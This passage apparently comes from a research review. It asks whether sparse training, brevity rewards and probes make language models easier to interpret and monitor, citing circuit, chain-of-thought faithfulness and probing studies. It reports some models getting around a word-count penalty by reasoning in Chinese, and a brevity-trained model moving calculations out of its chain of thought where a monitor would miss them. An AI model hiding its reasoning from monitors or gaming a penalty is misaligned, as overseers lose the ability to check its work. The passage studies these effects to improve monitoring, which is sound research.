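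A class circuit contained 15.0 percent of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6 to 15.9 percent in four sparse versions. The sparse circuits had about a third or a ninth as many weights as the dense ones, depending on how many weights Zhang had removed, but only because the whole model had fewer. Without the safeguard, the dense model's circuits lost much more accuracy than the sparsest models' circuits, which made the sparse models look simpler than they were.

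Zhang's result doesn't contradict the one from Gao and colleagues, because Zhang removed weights after training, while Gao and colleagues trained with sparse weights. Zhang suggests that a model can organize its computation around a sparsity limit during training, but that removing weights later leaves the original organization in place. Zhang has not tested this by training the same vision model with sparse weights from the start.

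The study also suggests that careful extraction finds parts the model needs. Zhang removed 70 percent of a dense model's weights without retraining it, which lowered the probability it gave to correct classes. Restoring the removed weights within each class's circuit reversed 93 percent of this drop for one pruning method and 81 percent for another. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42 percent.

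### Why a small circuit can be a bad explanation

A second problem is that one behavior may have several possible circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as two different circuits both performing a task nearly as well as the full model. In the strong form, the circuits also share few connections. If both perform this well, their performance can't determine which one describes the model.

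Comparisons between models have a related problem, as Sheng and Fu (2026) found in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write short logic proofs, with 0 to 90 percent of the weights at zero. The connections in a dense model's circuits had low overlap with those in a 75 percent sparse model's circuits, sometimes close to chance. The attention heads overlapped much more, but largely because a fixed rule chose among heads with equal scores. When the choice was random, the overlap fell sharply.

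Sheng and Fu also found circuits that passed a more demanding test. Some components appeared in the circuit for proofs that combined two rules but not in the circuits for either rule alone. Removing these components from a sparse model made it worse at the combined proofs but mostly preserved its accuracy on the single rules. This supports the claim that the components help combine rules, because the test checked what should stay intact as well as what should fail.

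Smaller circuits can be less interpretable by other measures. Gao and colleagues tested whether the nodes in their circuits work as simple on-off signals by restricting each node to two values. This generally worked better in models with more non-zero weights, although those models had larger circuits. Explaining a smaller circuit may therefore require explaining what different activation strengths mean, as in the bracket counter, where the strength represents depth.

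Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing. This test replaces the value of any node that an explanation treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs, instead of just its average. It also swaps activations that the explanation claims mean the same thing. Neither change should affect the result. Requiring circuits to pass such a test would prevent the search from succeeding just by finding a convenient set of averages, but the circuits would probably be larger.

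### Describing one weight at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studies individual weights instead of searching for circuits. It tests whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model trained on. The weights come from the MLP layers of four models: one from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text.

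Their program removes one weight and finds the positions in the text where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short computer programs. For example, one description of a weight from Gao and colleagues' model is that the current word is `import` or `from`.

Each description then has to pass a test of how well it accounts for the weight's effect. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, the description accounts for 90 percent of the weight's effect. If restoring it only where the description doesn't apply leaves the loss 0.00095 above normal, those positions account for 5 percent. The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so the description scores 0.90, above the passing mark of 0.75.

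A description also can't apply to more than half of all positions, because one that applied everywhere would trivially account for the whole effect. This rule limits guessing too, since a description that applied to a random half of the text would score about 0.5, well below the passing mark.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested each description on text that the language model hadn't seen. In the strictest version of the test, which used ten separate samples, a weight passed only if its average score was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of non-zero weights that passed.

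| Model | Original text (%) | One new sample (%) | Ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Replication, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Replication, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two replication models provide the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. Between them, sparse training raised the pass rate on the strictest test from 1.5 to 9.6 percent. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change which models did better. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal noticeably affected the loss passed the strictest test.

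The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 percent, which doesn't match any column in its main table. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which matches the test on one new sample. The stricter rates are safer to use because they exclude descriptions that passed on one sample by luck.

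By that measure, at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights in both sparse models lack a reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that most parameters in these models are nonetheless interpretable, because the zeros do nothing. That is true, but it would be true even if nobody could describe a single non-zero weight. A more useful benefit of sparsity is that it leaves far fewer weights to explain. For every 100 possible connections, the replication's sparse model has about two non-zero weights, while its dense model has about 98 that lack a reliable description.

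Some weights may have failed only because their descriptions were too simple. One weight in the quote-closing circuit matters at positions inside an open string. The best description that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83. Most successful descriptions concern one token or its immediate neighbors, and a program of this kind can't easily express an idea like "this phrase refers to a person".

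Single weights can also show distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activations. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers in general, but its nine non-zero input weights have separate descriptions, including weights for numbers with one, two or three digits. These descriptions cover when a weight matters but not how it affects the model's answer, so they are far from a full explanation. The tests also used only new text of the same kind as the training data, and a monitor would need the descriptions to hold on unfamiliar inputs too.

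### Adding sparse connections afterward

Because sparse training is inefficient, other researchers have looked for sparse connections in existing models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a dense weight matrix with two sparse matrices whose product is close to the original. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices, and each unit connects to a few inputs and a few outputs.

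Researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small with sparse matrices, then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model had a prediction loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights. The replacement needed 20.6 million tokens of text and training from scratch needed 2.88 billion, but the first figure excludes the text OpenAI had already used to train GPT-2.

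The two models had circuits of similar quality on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch had almost no effect on its performance or even improved it, so the circuit wasn't necessary for the behavior. The replacement model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks. This is only weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' approach, because the model trained from scratch had just 68 percent of its weights at zero and no limit on its activations.

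Yan and colleagues also applied their method to Qwen3.5-27B, but replaced only one of its matrices. At the same prediction loss, the new units gave circuits with fewer edges than a transcoder did. It is not yet clear whether the method works when it replaces every matrix in a model that large, because small errors in each layer can add up. In GPT-2 Small, these errors raised the loss to 3.90 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improves the predictions by changing the weights, so the fine-tuned model, like a model with a sparse readout, may no longer compute its answers the way the original did.

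Researchers may be able to trace sparse circuits in some dense models without learning new units, such as sparse autoencoder features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that ordinary MLP neurons can describe a language model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features can, and used those neurons to trace circuits without retraining the model. If this works for a wide range of behaviors, researchers could find fairly small circuits in existing models without sparse training, but they would still have to check that the neurons have clear meanings and that the circuits are faithful.

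## Does rewarding short or localized responses make a model easier to follow?

A reward for short or localized responses acts only on what the model writes, unlike a limit on weights or activations. Most research on such rewards has looked at the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. This reasoning is also an output, and it may omit or misdescribe what the model's layers do. Changes in it are therefore only indirect evidence about the model's internals.

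In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training for brevity, it wrote more than a page about fingers, binary numbers and the axioms of arithmetic. Afterward it wrote three sentences. The answer was 2 both times, and the model almost certainly didn't need the axioms to find it, so the longer text was probably no better as a record of the computation.

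### Rewarding brevity

Arora and Zanette's reward for each response is

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The number z is the response's length minus the average length of the model's other correct responses to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of those lengths. The function σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1.

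Suppose α is 0.4 and the correct responses average 3,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,000. A correct 2,000-token response has z = −1 and σ(z) = 0.27, so its reward is 0.89. A correct 4,000-token response has z = 1 and σ(z) = 0.73, so its reward is 0.71. A wrong answer of any length gets zero.

A reward for short responses counts tokens regardless of content, so the model can increase its reward as much by dropping the sentence that reveals why it chose an answer as by dropping filler. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) lists length penalties as one reason to expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that penalizing content in final outputs can also remove it from the written reasoning.

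With α = 0.4, Arora and Zanette's larger model (7 billion parameters) used about 1,700 tokens per problem on a standard math test instead of 4,100, and its accuracy fell from 93 to 84 percent. It backtracked about 6 times per problem instead of 19, and checked its work about once instead of four or five times. On a currency problem, a model trained with α = 0.2 did the calculations in its chain of thought. With α = 0.4, the chain of thought listed three steps without any numbers, and the calculations appeared in the answer, where a monitor that read only the chain of thought would have missed them.

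### Does the model admit using a hint?

Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor believes that the answer is D". If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it, and the model should say so in its chain of thought. The resulting score is closer to a measure of monitorability for one known influence, although many papers call it a faithfulness score. A model could admit using the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

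Arora and Zanette looked for words such as "Stanford" or "Professor" in the reasoning whenever the model switched to the hinted answer. The original model scored 0.622. With the length penalty α set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the scores were 0.583, 0.480, 0.518 and 0.515. A comparable model without training in long reasoning scored 0.301. All four models trained for brevity scored lower than the original, but the score didn't fall steadily as the penalty increased. Arora and Zanette don't report a score for a model given the same training without the penalty, so the extra training itself may explain some of the drop.

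Experiments in early 2026 found the reverse. Researchers trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on math problems with essentially the same reward, then tested them on 5,000 questions with several kinds of hint. The models were more likely to admit relying on the hint when the length penalty was stronger and when training lasted longer. Across versions of the models, the admission rate rose roughly linearly as reasoning on a separate math test got shorter. The most compressed version of Qwen3-4B still wrote about 15 percent as much as the original, so the trend may not hold for even shorter reasoning.

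One possible explanation is that the original model already admitted using the hint more often in short responses, and training just made short responses more common. To test this, the researchers compared responses of similar length and found that the models trained for brevity still admitted using the hint more often. They then calculated how much of the increase the change in lengths could explain. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the original model admits using the hint in 60 percent of short responses and 40 percent of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, for an average of 50 percent. If training makes 90 percent of responses short, the same rates would give an average of 58 percent. If the trained model's average is 69.5 percent, length explains 8 of the 19.5 points gained, leaving 59 percent of the gain unexplained. The researchers found about the same unexplained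 share for Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty.

Much of the disagreement with Arora and Zanette comes from how the studies define an admission. The 2026 experiments used a language model as a judge, which counted an admission only if the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A response that mentions the professor but claims to have reasoned independently passes a keyword search but fails this test. When the researchers applied both standards to Arora and Zanette's trained models, the share of responses that mentioned the hint roughly matched the published scores, while the share that admitted relying on it rose with the penalty. Moving the hint to the beginning, middle or end of the prompt also changed the scores considerably.

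The stricter standard is better for monitoring, which requires determining whether the hint affected the answer. A keyword search also disadvantages short responses, which have less room to mention the hint in passing.

The researchers then asked the models whether the hint had been a significant input. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the model trained for brevity was more likely to say yes, even when it was shown the original model's reasoning instead of its own. This suggests that the training changed more than the length of the text. However, these replies are also outputs, so they are not direct evidence about the model's internal representations.

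The researchers also looked for a cause in the activations. They subtracted the average activations for responses that hid the hint's influence from the average for those that admitted it, hoping to find a direction that brevity training strengthens. The direction could help classify new responses to hinted questions. Adding it made the model more candid, but subtracting it didn't make the model less candid, which it should have done if the direction controlled candor. On the math problems used for training, activations along this direction also fell outside the range seen on the hinted questions. The researchers suspected they had found a direction for mentioning the hint and abandoned the search. The experiments therefore give no clear evidence that the models' internals became more candid or easier to read.

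### Why the studies disagree

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies that reached different conclusions. It reports that *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent effect of a penalty on word count. Some models got around that penalty by reasoning in Chinese, perhaps because Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. In the other study, by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), length penalties made reasoning less monitorable on toy tasks.

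Lewis-Lim and colleagues' own experiments help explain the disagreement because they measured two properties in the same models. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods to control response length. The first cuts off responses at a fixed limit. The second puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses that are longer or shorter. The third, which is closest to Arora and Zanette's reward, favors responses shorter than the model's other attempts. They tested the second method with three target lengths, for a total of 15 combinations of model and training setup.

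They measured faithfulness by how much a model's reasoning helps another language model predict its answers. The predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then guesses the model's answer to a similar question, with and without reading the reasoning. If reading the reasoning raises the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, it has removed a third of the errors, and the score is 33 percent. This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. One model's reasoning became about 70 percent shorter, and its score fell from 38.4 to about 21 percent. But another model's score rose from 29.8 to 33.1 percent even though its reasoning became 65 percent shorter.

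Most of the losses came from models that had become less consistent, so no explanation could have predicted their answers reliably. For example, when asked to predict diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99 percent of the others. Its reasoning correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91 percent of responses about patients in the diabetic range and in about a quarter of responses about patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still emphasized glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose closely, so the score fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent.

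Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability by adding a misleading influence to the prompt and asking a monitor whether the influence had changed the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that gets 90 percent of each right scores 0.81. When the influence was the user's own views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even with reasoning up to 70 percent shorter. When the influence was a misleading sentence in a medical question, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with the tightest target, 512 tokens, lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

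These losses depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length. Olmo3-7B trained with the tightest target wrote more than Qwen3-8B trained with a fixed limit, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83. Some shortened responses left out the misleading sentence. Others kept it but presented it as agreement with a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A search for the word "colleagues" would count that response as an admission, although it gives the monitor little reason to suspect that the colleagues' opinion decided the answer.

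| Research | What it measured | Effect of length pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Whether the reasoning mentions the hint | Fell |
| Experiments in early 2026 | Whether the reasoning gives the hint as a reason | Rose |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Monitorability | No consistent effect |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Whether a monitor detects the influence | Mostly small changes, with larger losses under the tightest target |
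| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Whether the reasoning helps to predict related answers | Fell in 11 of 15 settings |

The early 2026 experiments and Lewis-Lim and colleagues both tested whether reasoning reveals a misleading influence, so different measures don't fully explain their different results. Their rewards, hints and judges also differed. The safest conclusion is that moderate length pressure often leaves known influences visible, while heavy compression can hide them. All the models were small, and none of these results shows that brevity makes the underlying computation simpler.

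### Less text, more hidden work?

There is some reason to expect that rewarding short responses makes a model harder to follow. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that models tend to be more monitorable when they think for longer. At a similar level of ability, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. OpenAI had expected this because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in activations. These comparisons varied how much the models reasoned, but didn't test training with a length penalty. Still, if a model trained for brevity solves equally hard problems with fewer tokens, it may also have to do more work per token. A monitor would then need to read the model's internals more, and they could be harder to follow.

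Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, rewarded two small models for correct answers and proper formatting, without a length penalty, and examined their internals. Monitorability often rose early in training. The gains were correlated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. A model might therefore mention a hint more often because it attends more to the prompt, even if its answer doesn't depend more on what it writes. But this evidence is correlational, and attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses. Xiong and colleagues also found that allowing longer responses during training may reduce the gains, so a length limit isn't always harmful.

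### Small edits and side effects

A developer could reward a coding model for fixing a bug while changing as few lines as possible. Similarly, a side-effect penalty discourages an agent from changing things that its task doesn't require, such as files in an unrelated folder. No studies appear to have trained a model with either method and then examined its internals.

A small edit is easier for a person to review, but finding the right line can take as much computation as rewriting the file. Suppose a function should add the numbers from 1 to n but stops one short. A model could find the mistake by tracing the loop, or it could recognize a common error without working through this case. Either way, it makes the same edit and gets the same reward. Similarly, an agent that leaves other folders alone might keep track of who owns each file, or it might have learned never to leave its current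 folder. A side-effect penalty doesn't distinguish between these until a task requires the agent to work in another folder.

The closest evidence comes from the early 2026 experiments, where training for brevity also made some code edits more localized. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to move one method out of a class into a separate function and return the complete code. On two of the tasks, the most compressed version of the model usually wrote the new function correctly but often left out the methods that came after the old one, which didn't need to change. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, the model's performance fully recovered.

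The edits became smaller, and the model apparently distinguished between code it had to edit and code it only had to copy. But a language model that read the chains of thought couldn't detect when the code would be incomplete.

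## Do probes read sparsely trained models better?

Because a probe reads activations instead of text, it might catch incomplete code that a monitor of Qwen3-4B's chains of thought missed. But a probe can combine many neurons at once, so it may gain less from sparse training than a person who inspects neurons one at a time.

### Why a plain probe doesn't need tidy features

A linear probe with weights v gives the score vf on a model's features f. If training instead produces the mixed features Lf, where L is invertible, a probe with weights vL⁻¹ gives the score vL⁻¹Lf = vf, so it makes the same prediction as the original probe on every input.

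By the same algebra, a model's outputs don't determine its features. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that readouts fitted to f and to Lf make the same predictions. A probe is a readout for a task the developer chose, so their proof covers unpenalized probes too. The predictions also match on unfamiliar inputs if the same L relates the two sets of features there. Mixing features therefore can't, by itself, make an unpenalized probe less accurate or less able to generalize.

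The guarantee fails if the developer penalizes the probe's weights, which is common when labels are scarce, or limits the probe to a few neurons. It also fails when L has no inverse. In the network that stored three facts in two neurons, two different sentences produced the same activations, so no probe could tell them apart. Sparse training could help a monitor in any of these cases.

### When labels are scarce

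Lachapelle and colleagues tested the first case with artificial data. They generated 100 correlated features and made each label a weighted sum of some of them, plus noise. They froze the features and trained some probes on the true ones and others on a randomly rotated version. Each probe was a linear regression with either an L1 penalty (Lasso) or a squared penalty (Ridge), trained on 25 to 150 examples.

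When only five of the 100 features mattered, Lasso on the true features explained more than half of the variance in the labels after 25 examples. The other three combinations of method and features explained almost none. Lasso needed 50 examples to reach its best score on the true features and 150 on the rotated ones. With enough examples, all the methods performed about equally well.

Lasso works well here because it favors probes that use few features. A probe on the true features needs only five weights, but after a rotation the same prediction generally needs all 100. When 80 of the features mattered, using the true features helped lasso much less. Ridge, whose penalty rotation doesn't change, did equally well on the true and rotated features.

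A probe that needs a third as many labels would help a developer who has only a few dozen examples of a dangerous behavior. But Lachapelle and colleagues gave the probes the true features, so their experiment shows how much separated features help a probe but doesn't test whether sparse training produces them. To get this benefit, the developer would also have to choose a penalty that favors zeros and monitor a property that depends on few features.

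### Probes that can use only a few neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probes to measure how many neurons a model needs to represent a property. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. If it works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property, whereas if it needs k = 50, the information is spread over many neurons. Checking every set of neurons would take too long, so researchers usually rank neurons by a simple measure, such as the difference in average activation between examples with and without the property.

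Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many phrases, such as "social security", with combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether the text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but this varied by property. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, while others split into more specific properties.

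They also warn that a successful probe may have found a different property from the one intended. For example, if the probe's examples are politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to any person would score well, because few random words are names.

All seven models were dense. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) applied the method to mixture-of-experts models, a common kind of internally sparse model. Each MLP layer in these models consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst and colleagues compared these models with dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token. They tested 58 properties in 12 models, using probes on 1 to 64 neurons.

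Probes did better on the mixture-of-experts models than on the dense models, and the gap was largest when the probes used a single neuron. We would expect this if the dense models contain much of the same information but spread it over more neurons. The gap was also larger for models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar gap for properties related to personalization.

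The comparison favors mixture-of-experts models in two ways, though. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. A monitor would have to work on every token, including those sent to other experts. They also reported the best expert in the best layer, which gave these models many more chances to score well. The models being compared also differed in more than sparsity.

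The 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released would allow a cleaner test of internal sparsity. They share a random seed and training data order, and differ only in how many neurons each layer has and how many can be active. One of the dense models predicts text about as well as the Sparse Transformer, so researchers could train the same probes on both and compare how many labels the probes need for each model.

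### Sparse features found after training

Sparse autoencoders can give probes sparse features without retraining the model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they trained a probe with an L1 penalty on the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them. They compared this probe with five methods that read the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

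When many methods are compared on many tasks, autoencoder probes would sometimes win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a developer who, for each task, picks the method that scores best on validation data and then measures it on separate test data. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the developer's options improved the test results.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of autoencoder features |
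|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Up to 1,024 examples | Slightly worse on average |
| Few labels | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight tasks, with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

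In one test by Kantamneni and colleagues, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature with a clear description can still be narrower than the concept a monitor needs to detect.

A stronger baseline also removed most of the autoencoder probes' apparent advantage. When the probes could use features from every token, they beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of tasks. After Kantamneni and colleagues let the baseline combine information across tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

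The features did better on a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On the sentences where the original label seemed wrong, a single feature for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

These results are strong evidence that current autoencoders are unlikely to improve probes. They are weaker evidence about sparse training, because an autoencoder may miss the model's real features, as one did in the Sparse Transformer. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even a model's true features might help probes only slightly.

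*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that linear probes have a weakness that ordinary tests don't reveal. Under superposition, a property can lie along a direction in the activations and still be hard for a linear probe to read, because other active concepts interfere. The paper roughly estimates that if a model represents a million concepts and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, and a linear one needs about 20,000. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which by this estimate is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

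They tested this on artificial data in which some combinations of concepts appeared only after training. For each input, their method searches for a small set of concept directions that adds up to the activations. Given the true directions, it was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it had to learn the directions, it was 92 percent accurate with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe, but it did worse than the probe with many more concepts. Autoencoder features gave no consistent advantage at any size.

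On eight real text-classification tasks, the differences were small. Average accuracy for Gemma-2-2B was 95.8 percent with the paper's method, 95.6 percent with a plain probe and 94.6 percent with an autoencoder. These tasks didn't hold out particular combinations of concepts from training, so they didn't test the case where linear probes should fail.

This suggests that sparse training could help probes in a way the invariance argument doesn't rule out. A linear probe should pick up less interference from a model with less superposition, especially when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues didn't train such models, so this remains a prediction.

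### Matched models with sparse outputs

The closest test of training for sparse outputs comes from contrastive learning, a way to train image networks without labels. The network learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photo and dissimilar outputs for different photos. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added one constraint, a ReLU that prevents negative outputs.

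This change makes the outputs sparse. Without it, two unrelated photos could have the outputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their similarity is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, even though both features are active for both photos. Non-negative outputs can't cancel, so two photos have zero similarity only if they share no active features. Wang and colleagues found that about 90 percent of the output features were zero for a typical image, and that each feature tended to respond to images of one class. The constraint also rules out most rotations, because they would make some outputs negative.

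In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with and without the constraint, froze them, and fitted linear classifiers to their features. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and tested the classifiers on correct labels. The table gives the accuracy in percent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Wrong training labels (%) | Ordinary network | Non-negative outputs | Ordinary network with a sparse autoencoder |
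|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| 50 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 |
| 90 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.9 |

A classifier can still learn something when 90 percent of the labels are wrong, because the right class keeps 10 percent of the labels and each wrong class gets only about 0.9 percent. With clean labels, the constraint made no difference here and reduced accuracy by 1.7 points on a second dataset, CIFAR-100. Its benefit grew as the share of wrong labels rose. It also helped when Zhang and colleagues trained on clean images and tested on noisy ones.

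This is the best evidence that training for sparse outputs can help a probe. It fits the theory, since the benefit appears when training data are unreliable. But adding an autoencoder to the ordinary network gave most of the improvement without retraining the network. Zhang and colleagues also report better results with few labels, but they fine-tuned the whole network in that experiment, so it doesn't show that a probe would need fewer labels.

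Kornblith and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in image classifiers, where training with squared error made the last hidden layer sparser but harder to probe for new classes. However, Zhang and colleagues probed for classes in the same kind of images the networks had trained on, while Kornblith and colleagues mostly probed for distinctions that the original labels didn't require. Neural collapse tends to erase such distinctions. Among the eight new datasets, accuracy fell least on the pet breed dataset, from 92.0 to 84.7 percent, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Sparse outputs may help probes read the categories that training emphasizes but make other details harder to read. A monitor for deception or awareness of being tested would probably need to read those other details.

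Later work in this area still uses images. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026), for example, measures interpretability and probe accuracy for several versions of the method on three image datasets. No published study appears to have trained two matched language models, one with pressure for sparse outputs and one without, and compared their probes' accuracy, need for labels, or performance on unfamiliar text.

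### Is the probe reading the model or learning the task?

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this for probes that identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

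A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Comparing only their accuracy on the real task would miss that the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and hardly changed its accuracy on the real task.

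Controls could also change how models compare. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 percent to 96.6), but probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 to 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make words easier to identify. A sparsely trained model could have the same advantage. Most of the weights that researchers could describe in weight-sparse transformers concern single tokens or their neighbors, so a probe on such a model might score well by recognizing words.

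Selectivity is an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task with random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on the control task must come entirely from the probe. The activations contain the word's identity, which the task requires.

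Recent work designs controls for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would restore the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain of thought restored it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

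### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a selective probe may read information that the model ignores. Researchers test for this by altering the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Amnesic probing, which Kantamneni and colleagues mention, removes the information a probe relies on. If the behavior stays the same, the model probably didn't need that information. A monitor can work without passing such a test, but a signal the model doesn't use may be more likely to disappear when the inputs change.

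Mixed features can make these tests harder to interpret, even though they don't affect a plain probe's predictions. Suppose a model stores f₁ + f₂ in one neuron and f₂ in another. The probe for f₁ has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron from the first leaves f₁. If a researcher pushes the activations by (1, −1) to increase f₁, then f₁ rises by 2 and f₂ falls by 1, so any change in behavior could come from either feature. If each feature had its own neuron, the same test would change only f₁.

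The Sparse Transformer gives an example of this simpler kind of test. One neuron in its circuit for predicting "eat" responds to hunger. When Korznikov and colleagues set this neuron to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" fell sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict words about eating, but the sparsity here is inside the model and doesn't come from pressure on its outputs.

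## Can pressure on outputs replace direct work on internals?

If training for sparse outputs made a model's internals readable, developers might be able to skip most interpretability research. The case for skipping it has four premises:

1. Output pressure is cheap, even for very large models.
2. It changes a model's internals.
3. The changed internals are more legible.
4. The legible parts include the information that a monitor needs.

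The case needs all four, and the evidence for them gets weaker down the list.

### Cheap, effective and legible?

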